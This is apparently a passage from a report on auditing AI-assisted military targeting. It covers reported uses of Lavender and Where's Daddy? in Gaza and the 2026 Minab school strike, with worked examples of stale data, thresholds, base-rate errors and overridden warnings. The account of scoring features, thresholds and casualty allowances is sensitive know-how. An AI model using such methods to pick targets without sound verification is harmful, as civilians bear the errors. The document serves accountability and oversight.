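Once auditors know which programs to examine, they still have to choose which decisions to examine. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, breaks target verification into stages and asks how a civilian could become a target at each. The table follows his stages. Forces divide the work differently, so the third column lists the people likely to do it at each stage.

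| Stage | Decision | Who is likely to make it | How a civilian gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which class of people or objects the force may attack | Commanders and lawyers | The class includes civilians |
| Choice of method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort people into the class | Commanders and the officials who buy the system | The method cannot tell civilians and fighters apart well enough |
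| Choice of features | Which signs count as evidence of belonging to the class | Analysts and engineers | Civilians show the same signs |
| Classification | Whether this person or object belongs to the class | An operator, on the software's proposal | The software malfunctions, or the operator misses its error |
| Identification and location | Whether the person or object found is the one classified | Sensor operators, with software | The force finds the wrong person or building |

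Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, because carelessness at one stage can undo the care taken at another. He imagines a force that gathers good evidence that a factory is a military objective, then protects its pilots by bombing from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because the attackers mistook it for a different building, not because they thought the embassy was a lawful target.

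Some of the features chosen for targeting software are the legal reason a person is a target. For example, a man carrying munitions for an armed group may be targetable because he is carrying them. Other features are proxies, which only tend to go with the legal reason. A uniform is a proxy because a soldier is a lawful target for belonging to the enemy's forces, whatever he is wearing. It works well when soldiers wear uniforms and civilians do not. Where fighters dress like everyone else, software has to combine many weaker proxies. Lavender's reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones often, and changing addresses often, which people who have fled their homes also do.

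Wolf uses the press reports on Lavender as an illustration without vouching for them. Israel responded that its wider targeting process verifies targets just as it would without the software. If so, the auditor should be able to see that verification in the files.

Older targeting procedures can miss a stage. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform has to classify him but doesn't need his name. A sniper sent to kill a particular commander only has to identify him, because others have already decided that he is a target. Software of the kind that Israel reportedly used first picks a name out of a database and later looks for the person, so the force must get both classification and identification right. Wolf finds that current targeting procedures do not separate the two.

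### One nomination, stage by stage

Suppose the software nominates a driver as a member of the rocket crew that uses the warehouse, but he actually delivers medicine to the clinic next door.

The trouble begins months earlier, when the force's lawyers approve attacks on members of rocket crews. A later version of the order adds "suppliers", intended to mean the people who bring the rockets, but nobody defines the word. The force then has six analysts to search 40,000 phone records, so a commander decides to have software score everyone and the analysts look only at high scores.

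Engineers and intelligence staff choose three features: regular visits to the warehouse yard, calls to a known crew member and a recent change of phone. The driver parks in the yard four times a week because the clinic shares it. The crew member is his cousin. He dropped his old phone in March. The software scores him 86 out of 100, above the threshold of 80. An operator confirms the nomination after checking that he is a man, which was reportedly the only check that Lavender's operators made.

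That evening his phone appears at a flat across town, and the force bombs the flat. He had lent the phone to his sister, and the bomb kills her, although no person or program had nominated her as a target.

An auditor who tested only the scoring software would find that it had worked as intended. Wolf distinguishes a malfunction, where the software selects someone who lacks the chosen features, from a failure of the features themselves, where a civilian has them. Engineers can repair a malfunction, but the driver's case calls for better features, a higher threshold or a return to using analysts, and his sister's case calls for a check on who was holding the phone.

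The auditor should therefore ask about decisions made long before the attack, including who added "suppliers", who chose the features and who set the threshold at 80. The threshold affects everyone in the database, whereas an operator's click affects a single nomination. Software can also apply a badly defined class of people to a whole district in an afternoon, so the audit should cover how the class was chosen even if, as the force may object, lawyers chose it without AI. Wolf sees no sign that Lavender played a substantial part in that decision. The auditor can count how many nominations depend on the word "suppliers" and ask lawyers whether including suppliers is lawful.

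The auditor should also record the time, equipment and risk to soldiers that each missing check would have involved. The law lets a force weigh military burdens when deciding which precautions are feasible, and Wolf accepts that some checks won't be. The force would find it hard to explain why it didn't confirm who held the phone if an available drone could have done so in twenty minutes, but the omission would be easier to defend if confirmation had meant sending soldiers into the building.

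For this force, the audit might cover every nomination of a person in the district from March to May, whether or not an operator accepted it. It could also cover the scoring and phone-location software with all their data, the orders defining the class, and the choice of features and threshold. Rejected nominations belong in the sample because they show which errors the operators catch.

### Changes after approval

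Any approval that lawyers and testers gave the scoring software before the war covered only the version they saw and the use they had in mind. Assaad and Dorsey argue that one review before deployment is not enough. Machine-learning models can change after deployment, and users find new uses for them. For example, experiments by Project Maven's operators led to its move from video analysis to targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that a new function can require a new legal review.

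Maven's role has kept growing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a formal program of record and in effect the central system in the Pentagon's effort to connect the services' command systems. CSIS considers Maven a poor fit for some of that work because its developers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or directing thousands of drones.

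Software can also go out of date without being changed. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales who spoke on the panel that Woodcock recorded, warned that circumstances change until a system may no longer interpret its environment correctly. If the rocket crews learn that changing phones attracts attention, they will keep their old ones, and the software will continue to pick out people who change theirs.

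Assaad and Dorsey divide a system's life into four stages so that checks can be built in throughout. They simplified these from a nine-stage framework by a research group of the engineering association IEEE. In the plan stage, officials define the system's purpose and identify the legal duties that apply. If they write that the software will rank buildings, an auditor can later notice that it has started to rank people. In the design stage, engineers settle the system's requirements and structure, including whether anyone will be able to find out why it produced a score. In the develop stage, they build and test it. The deploy stage covers training operators, bringing the system into operations and maintaining it for as long as the force uses it. Testing recurs throughout, including after software updates.

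The documents this method produces would give an auditor a dated account of what the force intended, to compare with what it is doing now. Assaad and Dorsey expect the method to produce systems that are lawful, reliable and accountable. That is too much to expect, because officials could document all four stages well and still choose features that fit the clinic's driver.

At least these changes should trigger a new audit:

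- The force uses the software for a new purpose, for example to nominate people instead of buildings.
- Engineers retrain or replace a model, or a data source appears or disappears.
- Commanders redefine the class of targets or move the threshold.
- The force moves to another region, or the enemy or the civilian population changes its behaviour.
- Reviewers get less time or more cases, or engineers connect the software directly to a weapon.
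- An attack harms civilians unexpectedly, or someone stops such an attack at the last moment.

A fixed date, such as once a year, catches gradual changes that nobody reported.

The size of an audit should depend on what has changed in the system. An update that adds a clinic to the No Strike List should take effect immediately, because delaying it for a month-long audit would put patients at risk. For routine updates, testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored nominations, and the auditor can examine the people or buildings that only one version selects. A new purpose or class of targets requires a full audit, because the stored nominations no longer represent what the system will be used for.

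Frequent updates are likely in the United States because the White House memorandum instructs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It also requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, auditors will be able to start from a dated list of changes drawn from the approvals.

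### Who should carry out the audit

The people who know a targeting system best usually have a stake in its success. The table compares five possible auditors in general terms because their powers vary by country.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data and test results, but often not strike records | Knows the model best, but may know little about targeting or the law | Low, because it sells the system |
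| Military tester | Can run the system in exercises and use classified data | Strong on performance in field conditions | Partial, because testers work for the same ministry as the users |
| Inspector general | Can usually demand files and interview staff across the ministry | Strong on procedure, but may need to borrow engineers | Moderate, because the office is inside the ministry but outside the chain of command |
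| National audit office | Broad legal powers, though secrecy can slow or limit them | Strong on sampling and evidence, but needs technical help | High, because it usually reports to the legislature |
| Outside expert | Whatever the force, or its critics, will hand over | Potentially the best on one subject | High, unless the force pays or can veto publication |

A national audit office is probably the best choice to lead the audit, provided it can borrow engineers and people with targeting experience. Military testers can run the trials it asks for. The developer should explain the model and correct factual mistakes but should not choose the cases or edit the findings.

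An auditor with legal powers can do little without staff. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal under which the Pentagon's operational test office would check that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

Outside experts can make progress without official access. According to Marijan, a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He was the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. But identifying a victim does not establish at which of Wolf's stages an error occurred, or how often the software makes that error. Outsiders need the force's own files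 to determine this. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use.

#### Working with classified evidence

Much of the evidence will be secret, sometimes for good reasons. For example, if the rocket crews learned the three features, they could avoid them. Auditors with security clearance can read the files in the force's secure rooms, as long as they draw the sample themselves from a complete list of nominations. Experts without clearance can help by writing test cases for cleared staff to run. The auditor should keep those cases from the developer until the test is over, so nobody can tune the software to pass.

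The auditor can then write a secret report that names the features, sources and buildings, and a public one that gives the scope, the criteria, the number of cases and the main results without details that would help an enemy. To discourage a force from classifying findings because they are embarrassing, the auditor can record who removed each passage and why, and give both reports to a legislative committee whose members are cleared to read secret material.

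Officials may also keep quiet about which systems they have examined. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review or would go through it. Outsiders could hardly judge the quality of the reviews without knowing which had taken place. A government could publish the name, auditor and last audit date of most systems without revealing to an enemy how the software finds its targets.

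## Checking the data behind a proposed target

For each nomination in the sample, the auditor first needs to know what evidence the software and its users had. A model can interpret a photograph correctly and still nominate a school if the photograph was taken before the school opened. To find such cases, the auditor has to trace the nomination back to the original observations, such as a frame of drone video, a phone call or something an informant saw.

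### Tracing a nomination to its sources

The table traces the invented warehouse in this way. Ages count back from the day of the nomination.

| Evidence | Origin | Age of the observation | Last check by a person | What the trace turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long crates in the yard | Drone video, labelled by the vision model | 2 days | 2 days ago | An analyst agreed that they were crates, but nobody saw inside |
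| A call by a member of a rocket crew | Phone intercept | 9 days | Never | The location is accurate to 60 metres, so the caller may have been in the clinic |
| Forty informants' reports of rockets | Language model's summary | 3 weeks to 14 months | Never | 31 of the 40 repeat one man's story |
| "Storage, no civilians" | Target database | 6 years | 5 months ago | The reviewer renewed the entry without a new image |
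| No protected site nearby | No Strike List | 1 year | 1 year ago | The clinic opened after the last update |

The auditor has to trace each item to its source because copying can make one claim look like many. The forty reports contain at most ten independent accounts. A claim can also be counted twice when one database copies a label from another and an analyst takes the match as confirmation.

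Each item also needs separate dates for when someone observed the building, when someone decided what it was, and when someone last edited the entry. A screen that showed only the last edit would make the "no civilians" entry look five months old, although the observation behind it is six years old.

Next, the auditor lists every database that holds information about the building and finds out whether a correction in one reaches the others automatically or somebody has to retype it. For protected sites, the auditor compares the No Strike List with newer sources, such as a health ministry's register, public maps and aid organisations' reports. The auditor also searches the list for clinics known to exist in the same district, to roughly estimate how often entries are missing.

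If the software warned that some of the evidence was old, the auditor checks whether an officer could dismiss the warning with a click or had to obtain a recent image first. The auditor also checks whether the commander who approved the attack could see that someone had dismissed the warning.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the base and the building in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

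In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the Associated Press (AP) reconstructs the morning of the strike from video, satellite images and interviews. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others were from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority. When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. He had left behind two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

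Counts of the dead differ. Airwars identified 157 victims by name: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. It estimates 157 to 168 deaths in all and 95 to 111 injuries. AP reports that Iranian state media gave a total of 168 dead. But in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report from July, Cohen cites Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed, or 182 people. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 had died. The list of names is the firmest minimum. A count of 168 children is hard to reconcile with that list, and someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

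The US government had not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the school in Iran by the summer, when President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Strong evidence contradicts him. Video and fragments point to a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to a March Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A preliminary US military inquiry also found the United States at fault, according to the New York Times report in Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A US official and a second person briefed on the inquiry confirmed that outdated intelligence was the likely cause, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

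#### What unnamed officials have described

Almost everything known about how the mistake happened comes from people who spoke anonymously. They told the New York Times that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

In 2019 an analyst reportedly noticed that the naval site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times for this account, which also found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the target database. A US official told AP much the same and said the people who developed targets did not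 know the building was a school.

Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database, according to press reports cited by 25 U.S. senators (2026) in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In another letter, senators complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. The senators relied on the press, so their letters do not independently confirm the reports.

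CNN's sources described a later chance to catch the mistake, when alerts in the software for developing targets repeatedly warned that the intelligence was years old. Three sources said the targets "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams relays, but senior commanders put them on the strike list anyway. Two of the three attributed this to "expediency", saying commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. This account comes only from CNN's reporting, whereas AP and the Los Angeles Times have both reported the analyst's discovery.

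The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If that age is right, the military already had an image showing the fence, but it also failed to update an earlier judgement of what the building was. A newer photograph would not have helped unless someone had looked at it and changed the label.

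Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported findings show a violation of the laws of war, because the military did not take all feasible precautions to verify the target. The school had been there for about ten years, and the senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. This weakens the defence that analysts reportedly could not update all the information before the strikes began.

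#### The database behind the target list

The main US database of foreign military sites, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. In *Defense Intelligence* (2020), the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the DIA's plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS. It found that MIDB did not meet current needs and that the DIA had not planned properly for involving the people who supply and use its intelligence.

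In November 2023 the DIA expected the replacement, MARS, to be fully working in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov (2023), but the official in charge later gave early 2026 as the date, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. OODA Loop's *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base* explains that the work is difficult because hundreds of other programs rely on the old database and engineers must test each connection. Engineers designed the new system to run beside the old one during the changeover, so an analyst could correct a school's entry in one while a planner was still reading the other.

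#### What remains unknown

It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is also unclear whether the school was on the No Strike List. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. He said staff cuts had stopped his office's work on updating it.

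How the school got from the database to the strike list is also uncertain. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests that planners added the building to a contingency plan for war with Iran when it was still part of the base, and that the plan sat unused for years. This is the blogger's inference, but an auditor could test it by comparing the dates of old war plans with the strike list. If it is right, correcting the database might not have been enough, because the plan would still have contained the mistake.

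No public finding shows that an AI error caused the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that, according to people familiar with the campaign, human analysts had missed changes in the satellite images. Semafor added that AI would be unlikely to make that error, but a later experiment casts some doubt on that. In November the testing company Vals reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of simulated trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The simulation cannot show what happened in February, though, and its meaning depends on what the model was given. The problem would be bad data if the model repeated an old entry calling the building a naval base, but poor image recognition if it mistook a clear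 picture of a playground for a base.

AI may still have played some part. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites a former senior defence official who said that intelligence agencies build their target databases in Maven, so the old entry could have passed through Maven without any model misreading anything. Faster nomination could also have left less time for checks. To find out, investigators would need to establish which person or program nominated the school and what the people approving it saw.

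Automated lists of AI incidents are no substitute for that evidence. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry marked as AI-generated, states that Maven "directly contributed" to a lethal strike on a civilian target. The claim came from software that classified a news article, so a count of such entries measures press coverage rather than confirmed AI failures.

#### The Pentagon investigation

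Within a week of the strike, military staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and what it did. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. One of the sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead at once.

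The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. The US official said the process had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had said in interviews. Cohen's sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. If so, the military again had a warning that the people choosing targets could not see.

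The 25 senators asked for the full report, a public version and a plan to prevent a repeat, all by 20 July. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

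### What a test of the model would miss

A model that labels a 2013 image of the Minab compound "naval base" would pass a test on labelled images, because that is the correct answer for that image. If the force relied on that answer in 2026, it could still bomb a school.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change from military to civilian use each year, and nobody updates the list. If *c* is the yearly rate of change and *t* is the age of the evidence in years, then

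share of entries still correct = (1 − *c*)^*t*

If 2 per cent of the correct entries go out of date each year, about 87 per cent (0.98^7) are still correct after seven years and 77 per cent after thirteen. If a model that labels 99 per cent of images correctly is given seven-year-old images of 1,000 buildings, it will be wrong about the present use of roughly 140. A perfect model would still be wrong about 132. Perfecting the model would therefore prevent fewer than ten of these errors, whereas new images would expose most of them.

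The 2 per cent is invented, and the real rate will vary. A port may keep the same use for a century, while a town that an army has just left may change in a week. An auditor can estimate the rate for a particular area by comparing old entries with recent images.

AI might also help with the problem. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This could have caught the school if it was on the map. But public maps contain mistakes, and an armed group could add a false school to protect a rocket store, so a mismatch should pause the nomination until someone checks it, not automatically delete the target. Checking still takes staff, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for targeting jobs.

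### Three tests of the data

#### Measure the age of the evidence

The auditor draws a random sample from the complete target list and records the date of the newest observation supporting each target's military use. Suppose the list has 5,000 targets, the auditor samples 200, and for 30 of them (15 per cent) that observation is more than two years old. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole list is probably between 11 and 21 per cent, or roughly 530 to 1,030 targets.

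The auditor should report the oldest entries as well as the average age. A list whose entries have a median age of three weeks can still contain a school that nobody has looked at for ten years. The acceptable age also depends on the target, because data on a missile launcher, which can move in minutes, goes out of date faster than data on a bridge. The force should set a maximum age for each kind of target before the auditor draws the sample.

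Age indicates only a risk of error. To find actual errors, analysts who have not seen the existing labels can examine recent images of the same 200 sites and write down what each one appears to be. If they find no civilian sites, the list may still contain some, because when a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. For 200 sites, that is 1.5 per cent, or 75 targets out of 5,000.

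The auditor should draw an additional sample from the riskiest entries, such as the oldest ones and those close to homes or schools. This sample will probably have a higher error rate than the full list, so the auditor should report its results separately. If any check finds a school on the list, the auditor should tell the commander that day instead of saving it for the report.

#### Follow a correction

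The auditor works in a copy of the force's systems, so that no false information enters the ones used in a live war. The auditor invents a naval store and enters it in every database. An analyst then changes the entry to a school in one database, and the auditor records whether and when the change appears in the other databases, on the No Strike List, and on the screen of the officer who approves attacks. The auditor repeats the test from each database because information may travel in only one direction between databases.

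The auditor should also look for copies of the target data outside the databases, including saved war plans, printed target folders and files that crews have already loaded onto aircraft. A correction could miss these copies, so uncorrected data could still guide a missile.

Testing a copy of the system can't show whether busy people pass corrections on, so the auditor also tracks real corrections. Suppose analysts made 50 corrections last year that reclassified a site from military to civilian. Forty reached the target list, after nine days on average, and ten never did. If the force typically attacks two days after a nomination, many of those 40 would have come too late. A simple remedy may be to suspend a target as soon as anyone questions whether the site is in military use, while a second analyst checks. Some suspensions will delay attacks on real military targets by a few hours, and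 the auditor should count those too so that commanders can see how often this happens.

Linked databases spread false information as well as accurate information. If an analyst wrongly labels a clinic as a command post, the error may soon appear in five databases. Each entry should therefore keep the name of its original source, so that the next analyst doesn't mistake copies for independent confirmation.

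#### Count the overridden warnings

For every warning about old or conflicting data, the auditor finds out what staff did next. Suppose that 600 targets triggered warnings. Staff obtained new evidence for 150 and overrode the warnings on the other 450 without new evidence. One officer approved 400 of those overrides in twenty minutes. The number of overrides is worrying in itself, and the names and times suggest that someone decided to clear the whole list at once. The auditor can ask who ordered this and why.

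Some overrides are reasonable. An officer may have watched soldiers unload rockets at the building an hour earlier, and the database may not yet include that sighting. The auditor should separate such cases from those in which the officer had no new information.

To estimate the harm that the remaining 450 overrides could cause, analysts can re-examine a random sample of 90. If six turn out to involve civilian sites, the best estimate for all 450 is 30, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 62. Commanders can then weigh that estimate against the time they saved.

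The same check can show that the warnings need to be changed. If the software flags every entry older than a month, including bridges and runways, officers will learn to dismiss its warnings without reading them. Engineers could then limit the warnings to entries where age matters, and have the software require a new image before anyone can approve an attack on a building whose use was last recorded ten years ago.

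## Testing how often the system names the wrong target

Even with current data, targeting software will sometimes produce a false positive, such as marking a civilian as a fighter or a clinic as a rocket store. A false negative is a failure to mark a real fighter or rocket store. Both errors can lead to deaths, since a rocket crew that the software misses may fire again. But an auditor should count them separately, because a false positive directs the force toward a person or place it has no right to attack.

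Many systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a nomination. The clinic's driver in the earlier example scored 86 when the threshold was 80. At a threshold of 90, the software would not have nominated him, but it would also have missed more of the rocket crew.

### Why an accurate system can flag many civilians

Suppose 100,000 adults live in a district and 2,000 of them are fighters. The software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the civilians.

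| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

The software classifies 98,820 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 98.8 per cent. Yet 980 of the 2,780 people it flags, or 35 per cent, are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of them adds many civilians to the list. The accuracy figure is high mostly because the software correctly left 97,020 civilians alone, and a program that never flagged anyone would still be 98 per cent accurate.

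If *b* is the share of the population who are fighters, *d* the share of fighters flagged and *f* the share of civilians flagged, then

share of flagged people who are civilians = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

The result depends heavily on *b*. With the same software, 9 per cent of the people flagged would be civilians in a district where one adult in ten is a fighter, and 69 per cent where one in 200 is. A force that moves the software to a quieter district can therefore end up with a much worse target list.

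Testing the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians can hide this problem. If a supplier tests it on 1,000 of each, it will flag 900 fighters and ten civilians, so only about 1 per cent of the people flagged will be civilians. The auditor should take *d* and *f* from the test and recalculate that percentage with a realistic estimate of *b*. Nobody will know *b* exactly, so it is best to report results for a high and a low estimate.

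#### Moving the threshold

The next table uses the same district with invented results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,200 | 196 | 14% | 99.0% |
| 80 | 1,800 | 980 | 35% | 98.8% |
| 70 | 1,940 | 3,920 | 67% | 96.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 140 fighters and 2,940 civilians to the list, or 21 civilians for each extra fighter. A commander who knew only that accuracy had fallen from 98.8 to 96 per cent might think the change minor. The auditor should report how many fighters and civilians each reduction adds, and find out who moved the threshold, when and why.

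Missed fighters are harder to count, because a random sample of 1,000 people the software did not flag would contain only about two of the 200 missed fighters. Auditors can instead check whether the software had flagged fighters whom the force identified in other ways, for example by capturing them. Those fighters may not be typical, so this gives only a rough estimate.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of software that scores people concerns Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) relies on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. *'Lavender'* (TRANSCEND Media Service, 2024) reprints the longer English version of Abraham's investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call.

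The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained the software on data about known members, and it then searched for similar features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people.

In a 2023 presentation, an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that Human Rights Watch (2024) believes was either Lavender or one that uses the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabelled learning", in which engineers give the software confirmed examples of one class, here militants, and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed. These training data contain no confirmed civilians, so they are not enough to measure how often the software flags civilians. An auditor would need a separate group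 of people whom investigators had confirmed to be civilians.

The examples of militants may also have been unreliable. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers among the examples. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned from people who communicated as civilians do.

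Officers set Lavender's threshold and reportedly changed it to meet demand. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said his superiors constantly pressed for more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly enough, the force attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets. When the force used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, B. said, the software started marking police officers and civil-defence staff as potential targets.

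#### The reported error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then reportedly allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

This 90 per cent should be compared with the 65 per cent of flagged people in the worked example who really are fighters, rather than with the example's 98.8 per cent accuracy, because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had already flagged. By that measure Lavender did better than the invented software. But if one in ten of 37,000 people was wrongly marked, the errors affected 3,700 people. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means that the number could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000.

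The true error rate could also be higher, because the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants as well as fighters. The result applied only to the threshold in use at the time, and a lower threshold usually brings in a larger share of civilians. If the staff relied on the same surveillance data as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes.

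The officers said Lavender mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said most errors arose because a target had passed his phone to a male relative or some other man.

The officers said that before bombing the home of a supposed junior militant, they had to check only that the target was male, because the two groups have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each check, which could be as simple as listening to a voice. The check would catch some errors but could not reveal that a man was a civilian. Suppose that 200 of the 980 civilians flagged in the worked example are women. Removing them leaves 1,800 fighters and 780 civilian men, so 30 per cent of the people on the list are still civilians.

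#### Where's Daddy? and the casualty allowances

To find the people on the list, the force used a linked phone-tracking system, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly followed thousands of them at once and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

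Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm how it works. The organisation argues that phone location data are too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. Abraham reports that attacks sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. These location errors add to Lavender's errors. If 90 per cent of the names are right, and the named man is at home in 90 per cent of attacks, only 81 per cent of attacks hit a house with a militant inside.

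Two of the officers said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed an attack to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. Previously it had allowed none for militants of that rank. To kill a battalion or brigade commander, it reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. These allowances make a false positive far more deadly. An attacking commander may accept 15 civilian deaths because he expects a military advantage from killing a militant, but if the target is a teacher, the attack brings no such advantage and may kill 16 civilians.

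#### Israel's denial

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

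A longer statement from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that being in Lavender cannot be the only basis for treating someone as a target. An analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack.

The claim that Israel does not try to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's 2023 presentation, in which he described ranking results and setting a threshold. The IDF's and the anonymous officers' accounts may otherwise be compatible, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the evidence suggests more interest in speed than in accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the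 IDF gives them access to its systems.

#### Differing legal readings

Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that Israel built the tools to help analysts, but under the pressure of war, officers began to treat their suggestions as confirmed targets. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, considers it reckless and criminal to kill someone solely because of a crude model's output. As evidence of haste, he notes that Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. But the officers said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, so we can infer little about Lavender from this rate.

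The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, describe the software as a preliminary step, after which senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine its proposals and sometimes reject them. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott, objects to relying on unnamed sources. He argues that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, and that Israel may well have used the technology to comply with the law and reduce harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch objects to the method itself, arguing that a suspicion score creates a presumption that some people are targets, when the law presumes that people are civilians.

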